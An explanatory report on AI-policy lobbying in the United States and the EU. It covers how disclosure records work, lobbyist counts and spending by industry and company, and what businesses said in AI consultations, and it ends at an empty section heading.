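# Which industries lobby on AI rules, and what their positions reveal

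## What are AI rules, and where is lobbying on them recorded?

AI rules are the laws and regulations that governments write for artificial intelligence. Some apply to the companies that build AI systems, some to the banks, employers and hospitals that use them, and some to the businesses that supply the chips and electricity. The European Union passed one broad statute, the AI Act, in 2024. In the United States, much of the binding law so far comes from individual states. Companies from nearly every industry try to influence these rules by hiring lobbyists, writing to regulators, testifying at hearings and funding election campaigns, and some of this activity is on public record.

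A rule usually costs most to whoever has to obey it, so it helps to sort AI rules by whom they bind.

### Whom the rules bind

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, that build and sell AI models. Rules for developers typically cover testing models before release, publishing information about them, and reporting serious incidents to the government. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most capable models, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the AI Law Tracker website.

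A deployer is an organisation that uses AI in its own business, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it. Rules for deployers concern high-stakes decisions about people in hiring, lending, insurance and medical care. Colorado passed such a law in 2024, aimed at AI decisions that disadvantage people because of traits such as race or disability. The state repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026, and the replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law focuses less on the technology and more on the outcomes it produces, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). Connecticut has a narrower rule, which since October 1, 2026 has required employers to state in layoff notices whether AI played a part (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid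 Lawsuit*, 2026). Almost any large employer could fall under rules like these, which is one reason so many companies lobby on AI.

Other rules govern the use of other people's work. They cover whether a developer must ask permission or pay before training a model on a novel, and whether anyone may sell a synthetic copy of a singer's voice. Their main beneficiaries are rights holders, such as publishers, record labels and performers. Suppliers face rules too. Export controls limit which chips a company like Nvidia may sell abroad, and planning and electricity rules determine where a data centre can go and who pays for its power.

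An incumbent is an established firm, industry or profession outside the AI sector whose business AI may change or threaten, such as a taxi company facing driverless cars. The AI sector here means developers and the chipmakers, cloud companies and investors whose main stake is in selling AI. A trade association is a body that lobbies for many member firms, such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The categories overlap. A hospital that buys software to read scans is a deployer, while the radiologists who work there are incumbents, and the two may well want different rules.

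Four kinds of public record show who lobbies on AI rules. They differ mainly in whether they also show which side a company took and how much it spent.

| Record | Side taken | Money |
|---|---|---|
| US federal lobbying reports | No | One sum for all issues in a report |
| EU register and published meetings | Sometimes, in minutes | One declared budget for all issues |
| Consultation submissions | Yes, usually with reasons | No |
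| State lobbying and testimony records | Yes, in some states | In some states |

### The federal reports

Congress passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act in 1995. Its first finding, printed in govinfo's *Title 2—The Congress*, is that responsible government "requires public awareness of the efforts of paid lobbyists". Under the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, someone counts as a lobbyist only if their paid work for a client includes more than one lobbying contact with a covered official and they spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff and senior people in the executive branch.

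The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) describes how lobbyists register and report their work. A lobbying firm registers each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. A company with its own lobbyists registers once its lobbying costs pass $16,000 a quarter. Both have 45 days to register, and then file a report called an LD-2 every quarter. The LD-2 lists the client, the lobbyists, the broad subject (chosen from a list of codes), the specific issues and bill numbers, the houses of Congress and agencies contacted, and the income or expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A separate half-yearly report, the LD-203, lists certain political contributions by the registered organisations and their lobbyists.

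Lobbying reports can count the same dollars twice. A company that has its own lobbyists and also hires an outside firm must include the firm's fee in its total, and the firm reports that fee too. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a searchable copy of the register, lists $2.81 billion in fees reported by firms for 2025 and $3.34 billion in spending reported by organisations themselves. These add up to about $6.16 billion, but LegiList's total is $5.33 billion because it counts only the larger of the two figures for each organisation. Trade association dues also overlap, because a registered company must include the share of its dues that goes on lobbying, and the association reports its lobbying costs as well. Totals also differ in what they cover. Some organisations may use the tax code's definition of lobbying, and those that do must include spending on lobbying state officials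 and on campaigns to get the public to write to Congress. Organisations on the standard method leave out, for instance, the cost of buying advertising space for such a campaign.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checks the accuracy of a sample of the reports every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94% of LD-2 reports, and every individual lobbyist named in 80%. These figures suggest that what lobbyists file is fairly accurate, but they don't show how much is left out, because the law does not require GAO to find organisations that failed to register or to check whether a report covers all the lobbying that took place.

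Companies that are absent from the register may also be lobbying. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) looked up 836 companies in the Senate's data and found that 185 did not appear between 2008 and 2025. The paper infers that these companies spent no more than the registration thresholds. That is slightly too strong, because a company need not register if no employee reaches the 20% threshold for time spent lobbying, however much it spends on executives' trips to Washington. A company may also lobby through a trade association. The Act then treats the association as the client, and a member must be named only if it pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and takes an active part in planning it. A small insurer can therefore try to influence AI rules for years without appearing in the register.

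### One fee, many issues

The larger problem is that an LD-2 omits details of the lobbying it does cover. In *Feeling the Elephant*, Cain Hillier tried to chart AI lobbying from these reports and examined one in detail. It shows that Microsoft paid $60,000 in the fourth quarter of 2024 to West Front Strategies, a Washington lobbying firm now called S3 Group. The report lists three lobbyists, all lawyers, whose past employers include the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, the former Senate majority leader Mitch McConnell and the Department of Justice. To this extent the system works, since anyone can see who paid whom and guess why these three people were hired.

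The report does not show how much Microsoft spent on AI policy through this firm. One entry groups artificial intelligence with emerging technologies, cloud computing, supply chain security, the law on online platforms' liability for what users post, privacy, and government surveillance. Two more entries cover antitrust policy and a pair of patent bills. The total fee is rounded, so the true figure lies somewhere between $55,000 and $65,000. Nothing in the report supports dividing it evenly among the ten or so subjects, which would give AI about $6,000. The lobbyists may have mentioned AI once or talked about little else. The report also does not show which congressional offices they spoke to.

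A reader cannot tell what Microsoft wanted, because the Act does not oblige anyone to state a position, as Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024) point out in *CHORUS*, their paper on state lobbying data. Reports for a client that wanted strict licensing and a client that wanted no rules at all could both list "artificial intelligence" in the same words. Researchers have tried to find positions in other public sources. *Large-N Bill Positions Data from MapLight.org* (2020) describes a collection of some 130,000 positions that organisations took on bills in Congress between 2005 and 2018, though its coverage depends partly on how MapLight, the transparency group that compiled it, did its research.

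The reports are supposed to be more specific than this. Under the House guidance, a description should let the public identify the client's specific issue without consulting other sources, and a bill number alone is not enough. But the guidance has no legal force, and the officials who issue it cannot enforce the Act. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Washington is responsible for enforcement.

The list of subject codes is little help either. Tanglis and O'Grady's *Generative Influence* (2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that organisations that lobbied on AI had filed under a broader code and typed AI into the free-text field. Finding AI lobbying therefore requires word searches, which miss some relevant filings and return some irrelevant ones.

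Keyword searches miss some lobbying on AI. Hillier's search did not pick up the antitrust and patent entries in the Microsoft report, although both subjects almost certainly bear on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady expect that some organisations that wrote "energy infrastructure" were lobbying about data centres, and their count leaves those out. Widening the search brings in irrelevant entries. "Safety" can mean protecting children from harmful content or preventing an AI system from acting against its makers' intentions, and a technology company may lobby on both. Hillier also searched for "preemption", which means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. Nearly all the matches concerned financial institutions, because few people connected the word with AI before the middle of 2025.

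Keyword counts are better evidence of who lobbies on AI than of how much they lobby. Tanglis and O'Grady report that about a quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, but this means only that AI appeared at least once in those lobbyists' reports. Counting all of their fees as AI spending would greatly overstate the total.

Some of the most expensive efforts to influence AI rules are not reported on an LD-2. Hillier's *Capitol Hill Climbing* (2026) describes two rival campaign organisations. Leading the Future, which opposes AI regulation, is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It has raised more than $125 million from donors including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs disclose their donors in campaign finance records. Public First Action, which favours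 regulation and has Anthropic among its major donors, is a type of non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

Regulatory forums are a less noticeable gap in the lobbying record. Data centre companies need electricity, and many decisions about it involve the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and PJM, which runs the wholesale power market for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Tanglis and O'Grady found that a consulting firm led by a former chairman of the commission represents the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, in PJM's stakeholder process. That work does not appear in lobbying reports. The Act also exempts testimony to Congress and written comments in a public proceeding, on the reasonable ground that they are already public.

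### The EU register

The EU records lobbying in its Transparency Register, a joint database of the European Parliament, the Council (where national governments sit) and the Commission (which proposes laws). Registration is formally voluntary, but since 2021 each institution has required it for certain activities. *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025) describes the process. An organisation applies by stating which EU policies it wants to influence and what resources it has, and the register's secretariat checks the application. Registered organisations can meet commissioners, their advisers and Commission managers, who must refuse meetings with unregistered lobbyists and publish their meetings, with minutes, within two weeks. Companies and trade associations declare what they spend on lobbying, and consultancies declare what each client pays them.

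The EU publishes records of lobbying meetings, which the American system does not. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU’s ear?*, counted 17,269 registered organisations in April 2026 and 27,523 Commission meetings since December 2024, when the stricter rules came in. Minutes can also show what a visitor asked for. Campaign groups can use such records to work out which subjects take up officials' time. Two of them found that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

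Lobbying records are weakest for the European Parliament. Members must publish their meetings but may still see unregistered lobbyists, and only slightly more than half of them consistently log an organisation under its registered name, so nobody can reliably match meetings to budgets. A company may also list a subsidiary's address as its own, which is why Google appears as Irish. Daniel Freund (2026), a member of the Parliament, objects that there are no effective sanctions and that the budget figures depend on what registrants choose to declare. The register's secretariat does make thousands of checks a year and can remove an organisation. Removal is a real penalty for a company that needs access to the Commission, but it matters less to one that lobbies mainly in Parliament.

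### Consultation submissions

The best source on why companies take their positions is what they write when a government asks for comments. In Colorado, for example, the state's law department drafted detailed rules to put the new AI law into practice, took comments in early September 2026, published a revised draft on October 6 and held a public hearing on October 26. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed for changes at the hearing, as Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

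In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that no duty apply until twelve months after the final rules are published or, failing that, for a grace period or staggered dates. Crenshaw objects that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding, and asks the state to publish an estimate of compliance costs. Other submissions propose specific wording. In *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), three trade associations (the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and Colorado Chamber of Commerce) offered line edits to Colorado's earlier law that tied the definition of algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing anti-discrimination law.

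No LD-2 is nearly this detailed. But firms write submissions for a public audience, and their requests may not show their motives. A firm that asks for a delay may accept the rule and need more time, or it may hope the rule will be dropped in the meantime. The Chamber represents more than three million businesses, and its letter does not show how many of them care about Colorado's draft or whether any disagree. The submissions also don't cover the views of firms that did not write in.

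### State records of positions

A few American states make lobbyists declare a position on each bill. Hall and colleagues collected such declarations in CHORUS, a dataset of nearly 13 million positions on bills in 17 state legislatures between 1997 and 2022. Eight of the states require or publish lobbyists' own positions: Colorado, Iowa, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Wisconsin. For the other nine, and for two of the eight as well, the positions come from hearings, where legislative staff note who spoke for or against a bill.

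A lobbyist can declare a position without revealing much. In Colorado, 57.5% of the positions in lobbying records are neutral, compared with 7.3% of those in testimony. Hall and colleagues suggest two explanations. Groups that want to bargain over a bill's wording prefer to do it in private, and groups that want to hide their real view can record themselves as neutral.

Colorado's 2024 AI law has the same problem. FastDemocracy's page on the bill, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, lists Amazon's lobbyist as "monitoring". It lists both the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the security company ADT as "amending", but they may have wanted the same amendments or opposite ones. CHORUS would be unlikely to separate them either, since it scores support as 1, opposition as −1 and everything else as 0. Its records also end before most AI bills begin, so anyone studying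 those bills needs the states' own filings. The positions in these filings are sometimes clear. For example, Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* lists the same civil liberties group as "supporting" a 2025 bill about AI and public safety.

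## Which industries lobby on AI, and how much?

Almost every industry now lobbies on AI in Washington, and more than three times as many organisations reported doing so in 2025 as in 2022. The fullest count is Tanglis and O'Grady's study for Public Citizen, which used lobbying reports filed with the House of Representatives from 2020 to 2025. They searched for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres or related terms such as "facial recognition". Searches for "AI" or a variant of it found 90% of the lobbyists for 2025.

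| Year | AI lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients | Lobbyist-client pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 | 1,669 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 | 1,617 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 | 4,792 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 | 6,110 |

The number of AI lobbyists barely changed until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and then rose every year. An "AI lobbyist" here is anyone who reported lobbying on AI at least once in a given year, usually alongside other subjects.

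The last column counts lobbyist-client pairs, so someone who lobbies on AI for five clients appears once in the count of people and five times in this one. Tanglis and O'Grady prefer pairs as a measure of activity because a count of people doesn't rise when a lobbyist takes on more clients, and a count of clients doesn't rise when a company hires more lobbyists. The number of pairs grew by 265% between 2022 and 2025, compared with 168% for people, because the average AI lobbyist went from about 1.3 AI clients to 1.7. But a pair counts the same whether it involved a year of daily work or a single meeting.

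The average size of a client's team, calculated by dividing pairs by clients, rose only from 5.5 lobbyists in 2022 to 6.0 in 2025, so most of the growth came from more organisations reporting AI lobbying. The total number of federal lobbyists rose by 1,036 over those three years, while the number working on AI rose by 2,238. Many existing lobbyists must therefore have added AI to their work or begun describing existing work as AI lobbying. For example, a company that lobbied on data privacy in 2021 might describe the same work as "AI and privacy" today. "Every client has AI embedded now," the head of one lobbying firm said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. It's unclear how much of the increase comes from relabelling.

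Data centres are the fastest-growing part of the total. Tanglis and O'Grady found 68 lobbyists who mentioned them in 2022 and 406 in 2025, an increase of 497%. The PDF of the study gives the same rate, but one passage of the web version gives 449%, which looks like a typing error.

### The industries and the largest clients

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91. Microsoft followed with 63, Meta with 55, the tax software company Intuit with 51, and Amazon and Adobe with 48 each. Organisations that few people would associate with AI also had dozens of lobbyists. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents power companies, had 38, the Retail Industry Leaders Association had 31, and the drug makers' association PhRMA had 30. Businesses and their associations held 91 of the top 100 places and accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairs, or 82%. Unions, universities,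 advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest.

Tanglis and O'Grady compared industries by assigning each corporate client to a category in the Global Industry Classification Standard, which investors use to sort companies. Software came first, with 1,448 lobbyists working for 200 clients. They call this 30% of all AI lobbyists, but their industry figures leave out non-corporate clients. Software's share of all 6,110 pairs is 24%.

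The table divides the number of lobbyists by the number of clients for the four industries that the study describes in most detail. The last column repeats the calculation without some of the largest clients. The table counts a lobbyist once for each client, as the study's industry figures do.

| Industry | Lobbyists | Clients | Lobbyists per client | Without some large clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
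| Software | 1,448 | 200 | 7.2 | 6.5 (Microsoft, Intuit, Adobe) |
| Media | 434 | 54 | 8.0 | 6.4 (Meta, Google) |
| Finance | 382 | 58 | 6.6 | 6.0 (Andreessen Horowitz) |
| Defence | 259 | 57 | 4.5 | 4.0 (Anduril) |

Media companies have the highest average, 8.0, only because the standard classes Meta and Google as media companies. The two had 100 of the industry's 434 lobbyists, and without them the average falls to 6.4, slightly below software. Classification also affects the finance figures, since the industry's largest client is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. The defence row overlaps with others because the study drew it from several categories, including software, so the four rows can't be added together.

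Even the corrected ratios mostly measure how many lobbyists a company has. A large company with a big Washington office may list ten people in a report that mentions AI, while a start-up whose survival depends on one bill hires two. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024) reports that in 2023 telecommunications companies had 9.3 lobbyists per client, technology companies 7.1 and educational organisations 2.9. Telecommunications companies have lobbied heavily on other matters for decades, so they already had lobbyists in place when AI came up. The ratios are therefore little evidence that these companies cared more about AI than the companies selling it, or that universities hardly cared.

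The media category also includes companies that want different things, such as Google, which trains AI models, and News Corp, which owns articles that AI developers want to train on. A rise in "media lobbying on AI" could come from either. Non-profit clients can be just as hard to classify. The Mayo Clinic, a non-profit hospital group among the top 50 clients in 2023, was counted as non-corporate, although it was four years into a ten-year partnership with Google that includes greater use of AI.

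Some trade associations span several industries. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, founded in November 2025, includes Meta, Microsoft and Google, along with ExxonMobil, the power company Duke Energy and a data-centre operator. It had not yet appeared in lobbying reports when Tanglis and O'Grady published their study. When it does, anyone sorting clients by industry will have to choose whether to count it under technology, energy or property.

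### How the 2024 study differs

Cheng and Tanglis's 2024 study for the same organisation reported "more than 3,400 lobbyists" in 2023, but that figure counts lobbyist-client pairs. The study found 2,136 individual lobbyists. The newer study's figure of more than 3,500 in 2025 counts people, so comparing the two headline figures understates the growth in AI lobbying. Using the newer study's method for both years, the number of people rose by 62% between 2023 and 2025 and the number of pairs by 72%.

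The search terms also changed. The 2024 study did not look for data centres. It found 566 clients and 3,410 pairs for 2023, while the newer study found 594 and 3,555. The difference of about 4 or 5% is too small to affect the overall trend.

The industry figures are harder to reconcile. Cheng and Tanglis sorted clients into 17 industries of their own and calculated shares of all lobbying, including that of advocacy groups and unions. Technology had 99 clients and 699 lobbyists, or 20% of the total. On the same base, software's share in 2025 was 24%. Using the 30% figure, which is calculated on a different base, would exaggerate the growth in technology companies' share of AI lobbying. Even the 24% is not directly comparable, because "technology" and "software" are different categories.

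The order of the leading clients changed less. The Chamber of Commerce was first in 2023 too, with 81 lobbyists, followed by Intuit with 64, Microsoft with 60, the Business Roundtable (an association of chief executives) with 42 and Amazon with 35. Financial companies were already prominent, with 383 lobbyists for 53 clients. Transport companies had 285 lobbyists for 52 clients, and many were interested in rules for driverless vehicles.

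### How much they spend

Lobbying reports do not divide fees by subject, so any total for AI alone is an estimate. Bloomberg Government estimates that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the last quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. It added up the full fees in reports containing any of more than thirty keywords, among them "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses", so the estimate is too high because it includes fees for work on other subjects.

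But the estimate also leaves out reports that companies file for their own lobbying, which makes it too low, especially for companies with large in-house teams. This omission can also distort comparisons. Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did in 2025, but that comparison excludes whatever Anthropic spent in-house. Anthropic's total lobbying spending that year was $3.1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

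A much larger figure comes from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics. According to Cheng and Tanglis, it found that organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on federal lobbying that year. Bloomberg Government's totals imply only about $170 million for 2023 and 2024 combined. Most of the gap comes from what each one counts. The OpenSecrets figure covers everything those organisations lobbied on, so a bank that mentioned AI once contributes its entire lobbying budget.

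A rough check suggests that AI is still a modest part of the lobbying business. Bloomberg Government's $130 million is less than 5% of all the fees that lobbying firms reported for 2025, even though 26% of federal lobbyists reported some work on AI. The two percentages measure different things, but they are consistent with many lobbyists doing some work on AI and far fewer working on it most of the time. The figures also leave out some paid advice. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its message on AI, but the firm isn't registered to lobby for it, so it doesn't disclose the fees.

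Spending by individual technology companies is better documented, although these figures also include lobbying on all subjects, not just AI. The table shows spending in the first two quarters of 2026, in millions of dollars. The first column comes from the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026), which credits the campaign group Issue One, and the second from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

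| Company | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

These amounts vary by source. For the second quarter, Axios reports $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft, both lower than Issue One's figures. For Alphabet, part of the gap may come from subsidiaries such as Waymo, its driverless taxi company.

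Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. The higher figure may count outside firms' fees twice. Both sources show spending rising during 2026, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact amount.

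Meta's spending has hardly changed over the same period. It spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), up from $5.8 million a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). The fast growth is at AI-only companies, which started from a low base. Anthropic first lobbied in March 2024, and it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

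The companies also lobbied on different subjects. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's reports covered children's safety online, privacy, AI transparency and energy, among other subjects. Anthropic's covered export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards and sales to the Defense Department. In June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that took some of Anthropic's models offline, giving the company an urgent reason to talk to officials. Two million dollars spent mainly on AI could influence AI rules more than six million spread across all the issues that affect a social media company.

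### Does most AI lobbying come from outside technology?

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that most AI lobbying comes from companies outside what people traditionally think of as the technology sector, and point out that software accounts for less than a third of it. But software is only one part of technology. Their figures count Meta and Google as media and put hardware and chips in separate categories, and the classification standard treats Amazon as a retailer. Adding Meta, Google, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz to software gives 1,638 pairs, or 33% of the corporate total.

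Chips and hardware can be added only roughly. The study's chart ranks both below finance, which had 382 lobbyists. If each had as many as finance, the technology total would be about 2,400, or 48% of corporate lobbying on AI. The claim probably holds, but by a smaller margin than "less than a third" suggests. Adding a few more AI investors and driverless-car companies could raise the share to half. But software includes companies like Intuit, which mainly sells tax and accounting products and resembles other deployers in many ways. Counting only companies whose main business is selling AI would make the share much smaller.

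Technology companies have many of the largest AI lobbying teams. Thirty-one clients had at least 28 AI lobbyists each in 2025. Sixteen of them are technology companies or a technology trade association, and these account for 55% of the group's lobbyists, even without counting borderline cases such as Netflix, Anduril and the consulting firm Accenture. Hundreds of smaller clients from other industries make up much of the overall total.

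None of this shows which side the other industries are on. By Bloomberg Government's count, the Recording Industry Association of America and Andreessen Horowitz each paid outside lobbyists about $1 million in 2025, though the association wants strong copyright protection against AI companies and Andreessen Horowitz invests in them. A count of lobbyists or dollars would combine the two. A large number of non-technology lobbyists could therefore mean that AI companies face broad opposition, or that they have many allies who also want light regulation.

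Some clients may be more interested in selling to the government than in shaping AI rules. Palantir, which makes software for defence and surveillance, had 16 AI lobbyists in 2025 and won $1 billion in federal contracts that year. A lobbyist at the firm Invariant told Bloomberg Government that companies come to Washington on AI either for a market advantage or for government contracts. A defence company asking the Pentagon to buy more drones would count towards AI lobbying even if it had no view on how to regulate AI.

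Lobbyist counts are also a poor guide to how much each client cares about a bill or how hard it would fight over one. Nvidia, Walmart and the American Hospital Association each had 28 AI lobbyists in 2025. Nvidia sells the chips that AI systems run on, and one decision on export controls can close a large market to it. Walmart could keep selling groceries under almost any AI law, though some laws would make hiring or pricing more expensive.

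Lobbyist counts can't support Tanglis and O'Grady's claim that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Congress has passed no broad AI law, and the number of lobbyists has risen, but lobbying also responds to what the government does. Cheng and Tanglis found that the number of lobbyists contacting the White House on AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, around the time President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Project On Government Oversight cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. Companies would have reason to hire lobbyists in response to those bills whether or not the lobbying worked, and some would be lobbying for the bills.

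## What do businesses say when governments ask for comments?

Unlike lobbying counts, consultation submissions show which rules companies want. Researchers who analysed them found that businesses usually accept some regulation of AI but want less than academics, unions and campaign groups do, and tend to prefer voluntary standards to binding ones. Few of them separated companies that sell AI from companies that only use it, which limits what their results show about industries outside the AI sector.

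### The European consultation of 2020

From February to June 2020, the European Commission asked for views on a white paper that set out options for the future AI Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) uses the answers to measure what different groups wanted. Of the 1,216 answers, it excludes 460 that lacked information about the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU. Companies and business associations sent 201 of the remaining 505.

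Respondents rated statements from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"), and Tallberg and colleagues combined these ratings into two scales. The concern scale averages six ratings of possible problems with AI: that it may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make it harder for people to get compensation for harm, or be inaccurate. The strictness scale averages six ratings of possible legal requirements, which cover the quality of training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy and robustness, human oversight, and clear rules on liability and safety.

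| Respondents | Concern about AI | Strictness of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses score 0.36 to 0.68 points lower than every other group on both scales. The true gap may be wider, because a union that wanted far stricter rules than any on the Commission's list couldn't score above 5.

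The average business nonetheless rated mandatory requirements somewhere between "important" and "very important". This is weaker support for regulation than it looks, because a company commits to nothing by calling a requirement important. None of the six questions covered how much a company would pay to comply, or whether the duty should fall on the developer or the deployer. A company could rate clear liability rules as very important and still oppose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault. The written answers were less enthusiastic. The technology trade association CCIA Europe warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation", and the French aerospace company Thales complained that the consultation focused more on concerns than on opportunities.

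Tallberg and colleagues also compared technology companies, which made up about a quarter of the business respondents, with other businesses. Technology companies scored about 0.4 points lower on concern, though the evidence for this difference is weak. On strictness they scored 4.06, against 4.22 for other businesses, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Tallberg and colleagues conclude that technology companies wanted rules as strict as other businesses did. But with only 168 answers, the comparison can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. It gives no sign that other businesses were pressing for much tougher rules than technology companies were in 2020.

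The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. Tallberg and colleagues measured industry strength with the commercial part of the Global AI Index, which combines 17 indicators, such as the number of AI companies per head and funding for AI start-ups. A business's predicted concern falls from about 4.1 at the bottom of the index to 3.8 at the top, and its predicted strictness score falls from 4.4 to 4.1. Other groups' views did not soften in the same way.

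The researchers had predicted this pattern. They reasoned that companies in a country with a strong AI industry have more to gain from an open European market, while campaigners and unions there have already run into more of AI's problems. The scores fit that explanation but don't test it, because nobody asked respondents the reasons for their answers. The effect is also fairly small. Across the full range of the index, a business's strictness score changes by 0.3 points, less than the usual gap between a business and an NGO.

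The consultation closed more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few respondents can have been thinking about chatbots or special rules for the general-purpose models behind them. Later studies cover more recent consultations, but none uses the same scales. Researchers mostly used AI models to sort thousands of written comments, which shows what respondents chose to bring up but makes it harder to measure how strongly they felt.

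### The US AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal policy on AI. In April the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 responses. At least three groups of researchers have analysed them, and two tried to distinguish between kinds of technology company.

The think tank Institute for Progress used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations and sort them into 20 topics. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that frontier AI developers, which build the most capable models, concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and America's dealings with other countries. They tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Other AI companies wrote more about government purchasing and AI's effects on markets. Industry associations, many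 of which represent deployers, also concentrated on infrastructure and deregulation.

Organisations that raised the same topic did not always want the same thing. "Standards and regulation" was among the most popular topics, and an organisation could raise it to ask for more rules or fewer. Most of the 194 recommendations on export controls called for stronger or more effective controls, but many also asked the government to make licences easier to get or to reduce the harm to American companies.

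In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) tried to code positions directly by having Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model read all 10,068 responses. The model assigned each response up to two of six "worldviews", such as "Accelerationist" (speed and deregulation) and "Public Interest AI" (rights and inclusion). In a trial, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on about 85% of the worldview labels. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but both models could be wrong even where they agree.

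The categories of respondent are a bigger problem. After discarding 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague, Carvão and colleagues had 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech", which includes venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "Civil Society". Civil Society includes every trade association and every large company outside technology, so JPMorgan Chase is in the same category as illustrators and civil rights groups. Lockheed Martin and Uber count as Big Tech. The study's main contrast, between industry and civil society, is therefore closer to a contrast between technology companies and everyone else, and most respondents in the Civil Society category were individuals.

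The wording of the request may also have affected the labels. Carvão and colleagues told Gemini to classify a comment as "National Security Hawk" if it emphasised American AI leadership in the context of international competition or the national interest. The White House had asked for comments under an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so a company that echoed the order's language to please officials could have received the label whatever its views on defence.

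Carvão and colleagues also read 45 submissions closely and found that technology companies broadly agreed on American leadership and light regulation but differed in emphasis. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, Microsoft and IBM gave more weight to trust and documentation, and venture capital firms opposed regulation most strongly. Anthropic was an exception in asking for mandatory tests of models that might threaten national security.

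Only three of the 45 came from companies outside technology: Johnson & Johnson, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. Carvão and colleagues found them more attentive to ethics than most technology companies, but Johnson & Johnson and JPMorgan still favoured voluntary standards. Three very large companies are weak evidence about deployers in general. The paper attributes the phrase "voluntary—rather than compulsory—standards" to both Johnson & Johnson and the software company ServiceNow, so either the two drew on the same text or one quotation is misattributed.

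### How much evidence businesses cite

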